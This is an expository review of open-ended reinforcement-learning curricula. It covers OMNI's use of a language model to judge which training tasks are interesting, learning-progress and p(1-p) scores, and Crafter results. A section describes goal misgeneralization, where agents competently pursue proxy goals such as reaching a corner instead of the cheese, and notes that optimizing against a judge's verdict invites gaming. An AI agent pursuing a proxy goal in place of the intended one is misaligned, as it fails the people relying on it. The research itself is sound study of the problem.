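# Language models as judges of which training tasks are interesting, and whether their choices break proxy goals

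## Background: endless training tasks and proxy goals

Open-ended training is a branch of machine learning that tries to keep an agent learning new skills indefinitely by continually giving it new tasks. There are endless possible tasks and most teach little, so the system needs a way to choose among them. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) asked a large language model to make part of this choice by picking the tasks that people would find interesting. In a successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), language models also write the tasks.

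AI safety researchers study a different problem with training tasks. An agent can do well on all of them and still learn a goal its designers did not intend, because the intended and unintended goals lead to nearly the same behaviour throughout training. Varied training can prevent this, but only some kinds of variation work.

### Agents, tasks and levels

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in some environment, usually a simulated one, and receives a number called the reward after each step. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, so as to raise the reward it collects. A task is something the agent should achieve, such as finding the cheese in a maze, together with a reward or a test that settles whether it did. A level is one concrete situation in which the agent attempts the task: one layout of the maze, with the cheese on one particular square.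 Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, write the expected return of a policy π on a level θ as

$$V^R(\pi;\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The reward function $R$ computes each reward from the current state, the agent's action $a_t$ and the next state. The term "goal" refers to this function. One maze can have several goals. For example, one goal may reward reaching the cheese and another reaching the corner, and a single policy can score well on both.

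An agent that trains on only a few levels tends to memorize them. The usual solution is procedural generation, in which a program creates new levels at random. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, built Procgen, sixteen game-like environments whose code varies the layout, the graphics and where and when objects appear. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on new ones. Agents overfitted the small sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. In another experiment, agents trained on the same levels in the same order every time. They became competent at the first several levels, but when they were tested on levels in a random order, they turned out to have learned almost nothing about the game in general.

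Domain randomization trains a policy on levels drawn at random from a fixed distribution. It is a standard way to prepare a policy in simulation for use in the real world. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) traces the visual version to Tobin and colleagues, who in 2017 trained an object detector only on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. The detector could then locate real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. Later work varied mass, friction and time lags, and in 2019 OpenAI widened the ranges as its policy improved, which enabled a robot hand to manipulate a physical Rubik's Cube. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies the same approach to language-model agents that use software tools, replacing sensor noise with noisy text and physical clutter with distractor tools. In its basic form, domain randomization maximizes average return over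 the fixed distribution, so a situation that comes up once in ten thousand levels barely affects the average, however badly the agent handles it.

Widening the ranges as the agent improves is a simple curriculum, a choice of tasks or levels that changes during training. Curricula matter because many tasks are too hard for a policy that starts out random. In *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs*, Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco (2026) describe intermediate "stepping stone" skills, which are hard to discover by training on the final task and impossible to list in advance without extensive domain knowledge. The right next task also depends on the agent, since a task that is too easy for a competent agent may still be useful to a beginner. Language models have begun to take over this design work. He and Xu describe systems in which language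 models write reward functions, randomization ranges and curricula. One of these systems, Eureka, produced rewards that beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

### Endless tasks, most of them trivial

Many curricula lead up to a known final task. Open-ended training has none, and aims at an agent that can cope with whatever a domain offers, including tasks that never came up in training. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give the idea a formal definition that depends on an observer. The observer watches a series of products, which they call artifacts (an agent's successive policies, for instance), and tries to predict later ones from earlier ones. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error about artifact $T$ after seeing everything up to time $t$. The series is novel if something harder to predict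 always lies further on,

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

and it is learnable if a longer history always helps:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

A system is open-ended for an observer if its output is both novel and learnable. A television that shows pure static isn't open-ended, because its output stops being novel once the observer has learned the statistics of static. A television that keeps jumping to unrelated channels isn't open-ended either, because past channels don't help the observer predict the next one. AdA, an agent whose training drew on 25 billion possible task variants, is open-ended for a while, but Hughes and colleagues estimate that its novelty starts to plateau after about a month.

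The definition doesn't specify what is worth learning. The observer decides that by choosing $\ell$, which fixes the features that count. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the practical difficulty with an agent that rearranges silverware indefinitely, in slightly new configurations. Each arrangement is a new task that the agent can learn. A curriculum based on learning progress, the recent change in the agent's success rate on a task, has no basis for dropping these tasks, because it measures only whether the success rate is changing. Countless such tasks remain even if the curriculum excludes everything the agent has mastered or cannot yet learn.

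### Earlier measures of interest: novelty and curiosity

Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* (2019) describes how the computer scientist Kenneth Stanley came to the problem through his website Picbreeder. Visitors saw fifteen variations on an image, clicked on whichever they found most interesting, and got a new set of variations on that one. In 2007 Stanley was breeding an alien face when its round eyes moved lower and began to look like wheels, and he ended up with a sports car. He had not been trying to make a car, and thought he might never have got one by trying. When he traced the ancestry of other interesting images on the site, he found that nearly all of them had evolved from images that looked completely different.

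Stanley and his former student Joel Lehman turned this into a general argument in their book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015). The University of Central Florida (2015) summed up the lesson by saying that anyone who wants a meaningful image on Picbreeder does better not to make that image the objective. Ambitious results depend on stepping stones that do not resemble them, so a search that scores candidates by their closeness to the goal discards those stepping stones. People who click on what looks interesting keep them without knowing how they will be useful.

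Novelty search was an attempt to get the same effect without the people. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, scored each candidate policy $x$ by its average distance from the $k$ most similar behaviours so far,

$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

where the neighbours $\mu_i$ come from the current population and an archive of earlier novelties. They tried it on simulated robots in a maze with dead ends that point towards the exit, and counted a robot's final position as its behaviour. Selection for closeness to the exit solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs. Novelty search solved it in 39.

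Lehman and Stanley then removed two of the outer walls, so that robots could leave the maze, and novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs. Selecting for closeness to the goal succeeded in 2. In a closed maze, a robot can hardly keep ending up somewhere new without getting better at avoiding walls. In the open maze, it can wander off in a slightly different direction each time, which counts as novel but teaches it nothing about mazes. Novelty search seems to have failed because such differences were so easy to produce, not because there were too many possible behaviours. When they described each run in the closed maze by 200 positions along the way, which made the space of behaviours far larger, novelty search did about as well as before.

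Woolley and Stanley, in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012), noted that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted domains and proposed bringing back human selection. Jeff Clune, in *AI-GAs* (2019), pointed out that diversity in a neural network's weights is often uninteresting, and that the challenge is to define a space of behaviours in which diversity is interesting. A person has to define that space, so the method still relies on a human sense of what matters.

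Curiosity rewards take another route and pay the agent for whatever it fails to predict. The agent carries a model $f$ that predicts features φ of its next observation $x_{t+1}$, and the reward is the squared error:

$$\|f(x_t,a_t)-\phi(x_{t+1})\|_2^2$$

As the model improves on familiar places, the reward there falls toward zero. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on this reward alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. With the best features they tried, the agent collected more game points than random play in 75% of the Atari games, though it was not trained on points. They suggest that this happens because designers build games in which players make progress by seeking out new things. If so, the result is due as much to the design of the games as to the reward formula.

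*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) separates several causes of prediction error. The model may have seen too few similar examples, the outcome may be random, the model may lack information or capacity, or its training may have gone badly. The error is a useful guide to exploration only when it comes from a lack of examples. Randomness produces the "noisy-TV" problem, in which an agent keeps watching a screen of static because static never becomes predictable. Burda and colleagues tested this by putting a television in a nine-room maze and giving the agent an action that changes the channel. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

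One remedy, nearly as old as the problem, is to reward errors that shrink over time, since errors about noise do not. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces this idea to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. Recent versions do well in small tests. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), a reward of this type fell to zero on random transitions after about 150 steps, compared with about 400 for an earlier noise-resistant method. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), which also rewards improvement, includes Schmidhuber's first curiosity reward as a baseline on a grid world that is half noise. After 35,000 steps, that baseline's error on the learnable half was still about 7.1, roughly the lowest error possible on pure noise. Curiosity is still used to create training tasks, too. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes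 CuES, a system that relies on it to make up tasks for language-model agents where nobody has defined any.

Rewarding improvement does not solve the silverware problem, however, because silverware is not noise. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes a similar case, in which a reward can keep an agent from getting stuck in front of a television that switches among a few preset images, but still leave it stuck forever in front of one that shows infinitely many new images.

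### Goodhart's law and borrowed judgment

Zhang and colleagues attribute all these failures to Goodhart's law, which Strathern worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In a maze, reaching a new final position is a fair sign of skill until selection starts to reward it. Their diagnosis carries some weight because Lehman and Stanley both co-wrote OMNI.

The OMNI papers use a language model's judgment instead of a written definition of interest. People can tell a worthwhile task from a pointless one without being able to say how, and they have written a great deal about what interests and bores them. A language model trained on this text should have absorbed some of that judgment, so one can ask it which tasks are interesting. A model in this role is an interestingness judge (the OMNI papers call it a model of interestingness). Hughes and colleagues also give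 priority to human observers, arguing that the aim is to produce things of value to people and that this narrows the search considerably.

This does not entirely escape Goodhart's law, because the judge's verdict is also a measure, and a system that keeps proposing tasks until the judge approves is optimizing for that verdict. The hope is that the verdict is much harder to game than a distance formula. That seems reasonable for silverware, where a language model should recognize the hundredth arrangement as more of the same. But the evidence from Picbreeder shows that people's taste preserved routes to results nobody had planned, which has no bearing on which goal an agent acquires along the way.

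### Proxy goals

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) uses the term goal misgeneralization for cases in which an agent keeps its capabilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. For example, an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end runs to that end even when the coin is somewhere else. Reaching the right-hand end is a proxy goal, which led to the same behaviour in training as the intended goal of reaching the coin.

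An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that was rewarded in training only for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order, alongside an expert bot that took the correct route. When they replaced the expert with a bot that took a wrong route, the agent followed it, avoiding obstacles competently but collecting repeated penalties. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, a failure of capability that did less damage. They use "goal" to describe behaviour, and their definition does not require the agent to represent a goal internally or desire anything.

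Whether training works against a proxy goal depends on the levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal $\tilde R$ is also optimal for the intended goal $R$:

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\subseteq\arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

If the cheese in a maze is in the corner, an agent that goes to the corner (the proxy goal) earns the same reward as one that goes to the cheese (the intended goal), so no amount of training on such levels discourages the proxy goal. In a distinguishing level, such as a maze with the cheese in the middle, pursuing the proxy goal earns less than pursuing the intended one.

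Training can vary in two ways. Between-task variation is the difference between one task and another, such as finding cheese and opening a chest. Within-task variation is the difference between levels of a single task, such as the maze's layout or the cheese's position. An interestingness judge like OMNI's compares tasks, while distinguishing levels differ from other levels of the same task. Even a large amount of within-task variation is not enough to prevent goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues used Procgen's procedurally generated levels and found that goal misgeneralization still occurred as long as the coin stayed in its place.

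Moving the cheese a few squares looks as trivial as moving a fork, so a judge meant to skip trivial variants might skip it. Or it might recognize, as a thoughtful person could, that an agent that has only seen cheese in the corner has not shown whether it learned to reach the cheese or the corner. Does the variation people find interesting include the kind that separates an intended goal from its proxy, or only variation that seems new to them?

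## Measuring which tasks an agent can still learn from

OMNI trains its agent on tasks that are both learnable and interesting. In its basic version, the language model judges only whether tasks are interesting. Zhang and colleagues measure learnability from the agent's record of successes and failures, using a calculation that they took, with one change, from an earlier OpenAI project on Minecraft.

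### Learning progress in Minecraft

In *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain: Minecraft*, Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to collect items in the game. Each task named one of 107 items, from dirt to diamond tools, and gave the agent five minutes to get it. Many items require others first, so an agent that practises tasks at random spends most of its time on items it cannot get yet.

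Kanitscheider and colleagues counted an item as learned once the agent succeeded more than 5% of the time. With random tasks, the agent learned 17 items. It learned 43 with a bonus for collecting new items, whatever the current task, and about 70 when the bonus was limited to items it could not yet collect reliably. Choosing tasks by learning progress as well brought the total to 82. Most of the improvement therefore came from the bonus, which OMNI leaves out. They described the project as "partial work". Because each run took 21 days on 32 GPUs, they plotted only one run per version, though they found little variation between runs.

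A change in the success rate is harder to measure than the success rate itself. Suppose one compares two measurements taken a time $\Delta t$ apart, each from $n$ attempts. The expected squared error in the estimated slope is approximately

$$\frac{2}{n}\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta t}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\mu''\,\Delta t}{2}\right)^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single attempt's outcome and $\mu''$ is the curvature of the true success curve. If the gap is short, the first term is large and the estimate is mostly noise. If it is long, the second term is large and the estimate misses recent changes. Kanitscheider and colleagues settled on a compromise that uses the whole history, comparing a fast moving average of the success rate with a slower one.

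### From success rates to a score

OMNI's version starts by testing the agent on every task at regular intervals. It adjusts each measured success rate $t_{\text{eval}}$ for the rate $t_{\text{rdn}}$ that a policy choosing random actions achieves:

$$t_{\text{norm}}=\frac{t_{\text{eval}}-t_{\text{rdn}}}{1-t_{\text{rdn}}}$$

A moving average of this number gives $p_{\text{recent}}$, and a moving average of $p_{\text{recent}}$ gives $p_{\text{gradual}}$, which changes more slowly:

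$$p_{\text{recent}}\leftarrow 0.1\,t_{\text{norm}}+0.9\,p_{\text{recent}}$$

$$p_{\text{gradual}}\leftarrow 0.1\,p_{\text{recent}}+0.9\,p_{\text{gradual}}$$

The learning-progress score is the absolute difference between the two averages after a function $f$ has reweighted them:

$$LP=\left|f(p_{\text{recent}})-f(p_{\text{gradual}})\right|,\qquad f(p)=\frac{(1-p_\theta)\,p}{p+p_\theta(1-2p)},\qquad p_\theta=0.1$$

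The function $f$ stretches differences between low success rates and compresses differences between high ones. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 becomes 0.19, while a rise from 0.6 to 0.7 becomes 0.02. Kanitscheider and colleagues wanted an agent that learns many tasks, so they cared more about its first successes on a new task than about perfecting an old one. Both averages also lag behind the true success rate, which delays the peak of the score. Favouring low rates offsets this by moving the peak back towards the moment when the agent starts to learn.

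Because the score uses an absolute value, it rises when the agent gets worse at a task as well as when it improves, so tasks the agent is forgetting get more practice. Kanitscheider and colleagues also tried a version that counted only improvements. The agent reached 79 items, nearly as many as with the absolute value, but it kept forgetting and relearning a large share of them. For example, if the agent got better at collecting saplings, the curriculum gave it more sapling tasks. It then spent more time above ground, improved at other surface items and got still more surface tasks. It forgot how to mine, and because the score ignored declines, the curriculum didn't bring the mining tasks back.

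Zhang and colleagues added the adjustment for random play because $f$ understates progress on tasks that are easy to complete by accident. Suppose random actions complete a task half the time, and training raises the agent's success rate from 0.5 to 0.7. Without the adjustment, $f$ maps these rates to 0.90 and 0.95, a small difference. The adjustment first changes the rates to 0 and 0.4, which $f$ then maps to 0 and 0.86. In a shortened test on Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, agents learned more tasks with the adjustment than without it.

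Three more steps turn the scores into sampling probabilities. The first converts each task's score to a z-score by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The second applies the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps each z-score to a value between 0 and 1, so that one or two tasks with extreme scores don't get all the practice. The third divides each value by the total so that the probabilities sum to 1.

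### A worked example

Suppose an agent has mastered one task, is improving at a second and faces a third that is impossible. Random play completes the second task 20% of the time and never completes the other two. Kanitscheider and colleagues centred their sigmoid on the 90th percentile of a normal distribution. Zhang and colleagues did not give a centre, so this example uses the standard sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-z})$.

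| | Mastered | Improving | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest success rate | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0 |
| After adjusting for random play | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0 |
| $p_{\text{recent}}$, before and after the update | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.10, 0.12 | 0, 0 |
| $p_{\text{gradual}}$, before and after the update | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.04, 0.048 | 0, 0 |
| $f(p_{\text{recent}})$ | 0.994 | 0.551 | 0 |
| $f(p_{\text{gradual}})$ | 0.994 | 0.312 | 0 |
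| Learning progress | 0 | 0.239 | 0 |
| z-score | −0.71 | 1.41 | −0.71 |
| Sigmoid | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Sampling probability | 22.5% | 55% | 22.5% |

The improving task gets more than half of the practice. Moving the centre of the sigmoid to the 90th percentile would raise that share to about 69%. The choice of centre matters more when the list is long. If only one task in a hundred were improving, the standard form would give it 2% of the practice.

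In the same example, the score responds slowly when the agent forgets a task. If the agent's success rate on the mastered task suddenly drops to 0.50, the gap between the two averages becomes 0.04, more than half of the improving task's 0.07. But $f$ compresses high success rates, so the score is only 0.005, against 0.239 for the improving task. If the agent failed completely from then on, the score would reach 0.29, but only after 20 evaluations. This seems to have been good enough in Minecraft, since occasional practice was all the agent needed to keep its old skills.

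*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) explains that a curriculum needs to know how much the agent will improve on each task. Nobody can measure that in advance, so most methods use recent improvement instead. An impossible task then gets the same score as a mastered one, and so would a task that the agent is just about to learn. If the agent has never succeeded at a task, it has no improvement to measure, and its only chance of a first success comes from the practice left over for low-scoring tasks.

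Testing the agent on every task also takes too much computation as the list grows. Updating a task's success rate only when the agent practises it takes less, but misses cases where practice on one task improves another. Gaven and colleagues instead train a language model to predict the agent's success rate from a description of the task, and compare its current predictions with those of an earlier copy. In their text-based test world, only this method enabled the agent to master a large and changing set of tasks. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the moving averages with the slope of a straight line fitted to a few recent success rates.

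### A simpler score, and the problem of luck

Another score needs only the current success rate $p$. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, follow earlier work by Tzannetos and colleagues and define the learnability of a level as

$$p(1-p)$$

One way to measure how much an agent can still learn from a task is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's chance of succeeding at it. This product is zero if the agent always fails or always succeeds, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at $p=0.5$. One justification is that $p$ is the chance of a success to learn from and $1-p$ is the room left for improvement, so their product roughly measures expected improvement. Tzannetos and colleagues proved a version of this for two simple learning settings. The product is also the variance of a success-or-failure outcome, so it measures how inconsistent the agent is at the task.

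Rutherford and colleagues built a training method on this score. By default, it tries the current policy on 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores. The agent then trains on an even mix of these and new random levels, and the method periodically repeats the selection. It beat domain randomization and other curricula in four test environments. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a related rule for language models that learn from automatically checked answers. When the checks have no errors, each training step changes the success rate by an amount proportional to $[p(1-p)]^{3/2}$, so learning is fastest at a success rate of one half. Errors in the checks can shift the peak, but it remains at an intermediate rate.

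The score fails when luck decides the outcome. Suppose an agent must choose one of two doors, and the game then picks the winning door at random. Every policy succeeds half the time, so $p$ stays near 0.5 and the task keeps the maximum score of 0.25 throughout training. The improving task in the example above would score slightly lower (0.44 × 0.56 = 0.246), even though it is the one the agent can learn from.

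Kanitscheider and colleagues had already made this objection to curricula that select tasks of intermediate difficulty. In Minecraft, an agent can collect jungle planks only if it starts in a jungle. If that happens 20% of the time, even a perfect agent succeeds only 20% of the time, and $p(1-p)$ stays at 0.16. Learning progress falls close to zero once the agent has learned the task. It stays slightly above zero because measured success rates fluctuate and the absolute value makes every fluctuation positive. With 20 attempts per evaluation, OMNI's formulas would give the jungle planks an average score of about 0.015, far below the improving task's 0.239. But z-scores only compare tasks with one another, so when no task is improving, these fluctuations determine what the agent practises.

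Rutherford and colleagues restrict their score to deterministic environments in which the agent either succeeds or fails. If an agent solves one fixed maze half the time, the variation comes from its own choices, and training can usually reduce it. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) extends the score to graded rewards by using the variance of the agent's returns, but it also assumes a deterministic environment. A task such as "collect jungle planks" violates that assumption because each attempt takes place in a different world.

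Some newer systems use the score outside these limits. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) has a language model write levels as programs for the game Craftax. Each program generates a new layout for every attempt, so a success rate of one half could mean that half the layouts are impossible. The system uses $p(1-p)$ to choose which level the language model should modify next and which old levels the agent should replay, and a level stuck at one half would score highest for both. Two other rules limit the damage: the system stops building on a level once the agent succeeds at least 25% of the time on a modified version of it, and it reserves some of the replay for levels the agent has not practised recently.

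Mitsides and colleagues also describe a problem with any score based on success rates. Craftax rewards the agent for actions such as eating and gathering resources, so an agent may collect those rewards and ignore the goal of the level. Its success rate then stays low, and the level appears too hard even though the agent has not really tried it. To fix this, they add a bonus for reaching the goal, worth at least twice the agent's expected return in the ordinary game.

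It is unclear how well any of these methods work in new settings. Sullivan, Pégoud and colleagues (2024) reimplemented several curricula in *Syllabus*, including those of Kanitscheider, Zhang and Rutherford and their colleagues, and tested them in environments such as the dungeon game NetHack. They found that popular methods were far less effective outside the environments where they were developed.

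### Learnable tasks that are not worth learning

Both scores depend only on how often the agent succeeds. If a new arrangement of silverware had the same history of success rates as the improving task, its learning progress would also be 0.239. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that $p(1-p)$ identifies tasks at the edge of a model's ability but "does not measure novelty or semantic diversity". A success rate also doesn't show whether the agent is pursuing the intended goal or a proxy.

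*CompassPlay* (2026) tests whether equally difficult tasks differ in value. In its main experiment, a language model writes programming problems and learns by solving them. The usual approach rewards the model for writing problems that it can solve, but only rarely. CompassPlay instead rewards problems that would push the model's parameters in the same direction as a set of 32 reference problems in mathematics. If $g(x)$ is the gradient of the model's error on a new problem $x$ and $g_{\text{ref}}$ is the gradient on the reference set, the reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

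$$r(x)=\cos\big(g(x),\,g_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Compared with the usual reward, average accuracy was 1.5 percentage points higher on programming tests and 2.7 points higher on mathematics. The programming result is more convincing because the gain in mathematics was about as large as the variation among the three runs.

This reward can also favour repetition. In a second experiment, on theorem proving, the model was shown a theorem, which also served as the reference, and had to propose a related one. At one point, 96% of its eligible proposals were near copies. A multiplier on the reward, based on how much the wording differed from the original, suppressed the copying.

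CompassPlay needs a person to choose reference problems that represent the goal of the training. Open-ended training has no such goal, so OMNI uses a language model to judge which learnable tasks are worth training on.

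## Selecting tasks by interestingness: OMNI

Zhang and colleagues use "interesting" to mean roughly worthwhile and new. Their usual example of a boring task is a minor variation on one the agent has already learned. They asked GPT-3, and in a later experiment GPT-4, to judge tasks from their descriptions. They first posted the work in 2023 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024, when language models were much weaker than they are now.

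OMNI has two versions. In the first, the language model only sorts tasks from a fixed list. In the second, which suits domains without such a list, the model also proposes the tasks.

### How the filter works

With a fixed list, OMNI repeats four steps throughout training:

1. It tests the agent on every task and computes a sampling weight for each one from its learning progress.
2. It picks the task at which the agent succeeds most often. GPT-3 then sorts the other tasks into those that are still interesting for an agent with this skill and those that are now boring.
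3. It sets the boring tasks aside, moves to the next most successful of the remaining tasks and repeats the sorting.
4. It multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001 and rescales all the weights so that they sum to 1.

If $w_i$ is the learning-progress weight of task $i$, the agent practises that task with probability

$$P(i)=\frac{w_i\,m_i}{\sum_j w_j\,m_j},\qquad m_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the judge finds task } i \text{ interesting}\\ 0.001 & \text{if the judge finds it boring}\end{cases}$$

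The prompt contains a few examples of this kind of sorting, a description of what the agent can already do, and the tasks to sort. GPT-3 labels each task from a short description such as "collect 5 wood", without seeing the game or the agent's behaviour. Its answer to a given question can therefore be reused in every run. The code that Zhang and colleagues released reads GPT-3's answers from saved files and doesn't call the model during training.

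The labels depend on the agent's skills. Collecting five pieces of wood is boring for an agent that can already collect one, but it might be a reasonable task for an agent that can't collect anything. As the agent improves, more tasks become variations on things it can do, and the filter removes them.

Learning progress and the filter compensate for each other's weaknesses. A language model may well label collecting a diamond interesting long before the agent can make the pickaxe it needs. Learning progress holds that task back until the agent starts to succeed at it. The filter cuts ten versions of "collect wood" down to one, even while the success rates on all ten are changing.

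When the filter and the learning-progress weights disagree, the filter almost always determines how much practice a task gets. In the earlier example, the mastered, improving and impossible tasks have learning-progress weights of 0.33, 0.80 and 0.33. If GPT-3 labels the improving task boring, its weight falls to 0.0008 and its share of the practice drops from 55% to 0.12%. The learning-progress weights differ by a factor of only about 2.4, which is too small to offset the filter's factor of 1,000. One wrong label therefore removes nearly all direct practice on a useful task for as long as the label stands.

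### The Crafter experiment

Zhang and colleagues first tested OMNI on the game Crafter. They chose 15 tasks as the interesting ones:

- collecting wood, stone, coal, iron, diamond or a drink
- making a pickaxe or a sword out of wood, stone or iron
- placing a table, a stone or a furnace

They then added 90 boring tasks, which repeat the interesting ones with a number attached. The number goes up to ten for the six collecting tasks and up to five for the other nine tasks, which gives nine repeats of each collecting task and four of each of the others. Finally, they added 1,023 impossible tasks, on which the agent always fails. These represent the many tasks in an open-ended domain that are far beyond the agent's current abilities.

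An episode lasts 1,500 steps, and the agent has up to 300 steps for each task. It receives a reward of 1 if it succeeds and −1 if it runs out of time, and then the next task begins.

The filter would raise the interesting tasks' share of practice from 14% to 99.4% if all 105 possible tasks had equal learning progress and the agent spent no time on the impossible ones. Without the filter, the 15 interesting tasks get 15/105 of the practice. With it, the 90 boring tasks together weigh only as much as 0.09 of an interesting task, so the interesting ones get 15/15.09. The assumption about impossible tasks is close to what happens. When Sullivan and colleagues repeated the experiment, every adaptive curriculum they tried soon learned to ignore those tasks.

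| | Uniform sampling | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of practice on the 15 interesting tasks | 1.3% | 14.3% | 99.4% |
| Share on the 90 repeats | 8.0% | 85.7% | 0.6% |
| Share on the 1,023 impossible tasks | 90.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Tasks learned in the experiment | 4 | 55 | 82 |

The shares in the table are calculated for this simplified case, and the last row gives the actual results. Zhang and colleagues trained agents with each method for 100 million steps, using 10 random seeds. Uniform sampling did badly largely because more than 90% of the tasks they put on the list were impossible. The more useful comparison is between learning progress and OMNI, where the filter added 27 tasks.

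OMNI's agents learned 82 tasks, but only 15 tasks on the list are interesting, so at least 67 of those learned must have been repeats, which the filter is supposed to keep out of training. The agents probably learned these by practising the originals. An agent that can reliably find a tree and collect wood from it can often do so several times within 300 steps. In the simplified case, the filter gives each interesting task about seven times as much practice as learning progress alone does, and this extra practice seems to have helped with the repeats more than practising them directly.

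OMNI came out ahead even though the count gives the repeats six times as much influence as the interesting tasks, which should favour a curriculum that trains on the repeats. This makes the result more convincing in one respect.

### How much the judge contributed

Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-3 with an oracle that followed hand-written rules about which tasks were interesting. Agents did almost as well when GPT-3 chose their tasks as when the oracle did. But the rules came from the same people who had decided in advance that the 15 tasks were interesting and the 90 repeats were boring, so the comparison tests only whether GPT-3's judgments match theirs. It can't show whether other people would sort the tasks the same way, or whether another selection would have trained a better agent.

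The examples in GPT-3's prompt also helped it by showing the kind of sorting that Zhang and colleagues wanted. GPT-3 had no special training for this role, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that human feedback could improve such a judge.

Another test in OMNI suggests that the task list did not require much judgment. OMNI replaced GPT-3 with a text embedding, which gives similar task descriptions similar lists of numbers, and grouped the tasks whose numbers were close. When the only boring tasks were numerical repeats, this clustering did as well as GPT-3. "Collect 2 wood" and "collect 9 wood" are almost the same text, so clustering can group them without any information about what people find interesting.

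In two further tests, Zhang and colleagues added tasks that were redundant in less obvious ways. One test added compound tasks, which combine several tasks into one, and the other added synonymous tasks, which describe an existing task in different words. OMNI again did better than learning progress alone. Synonymous tasks are clearly redundant, because a reworded task is still the same task. Compound tasks are less clearly redundant, because an agent that can do two things separately may still need practice to do both in one attempt, especially if the first uses up materials that the second requires.

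Sullivan and colleagues wrote their own implementation of OMNI, which matched the success rates of the original code throughout training runs of 10 million steps. They then tried the simpler score based only on the current success rate, $p(1-p)$, which did significantly better on Crafter than learning progress. They expected OMNI's filter to improve this score, but it didn't help.

The OMNI paper doesn't explain this result. One version of the simpler method already trained on only the ten highest-scoring tasks, fewer than OMNI's 15 interesting tasks. This might explain why the filter didn't help that version, but the filter also didn't help a version that sampled from the whole list. Some of OMNI's advantage in Crafter may therefore come from correcting a weakness in the learning-progress score. If so, the judge would add less to a better score.

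Curriculum methods may also look better in Crafter than they would in most other environments. Sullivan and colleagues suspect this because, in Crafter as in Minecraft, mastering one task usually gives the agent the tools and knowledge to start on the next.

### Whether repeats are worth practising

The filter is based on the assumption that an agent gains little from practising the same task with larger quantities. This seems to have been true in Crafter, but not in an experiment in Craftax, a more complex game of the same kind. In that experiment, described in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, agents had to gather 64 pieces of wood. They never succeeded when they practised only this task, or when their curriculum combined it with other tasks and used learning progress to decide how much to practise it. With a curriculum that gave extra practice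 to tasks a language model predicted would help with the target, the success rate reached 17% after about 1.5 billion steps. In the best run with this curriculum, the agent first practised collecting smaller amounts of wood, and moved on to 64 as it became reliable at those.

A judge like OMNI's could easily call all of these tasks boring for an agent that can collect one piece of wood. The paper explains what such a judge leaves out by dividing the value of practising a task $m$ into three parts:

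$$w(m)\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta P_m]\;+\sum_{m'\neq m} w(m')\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta P_{m'}]\;+\;\text{expected gains in later training}$$

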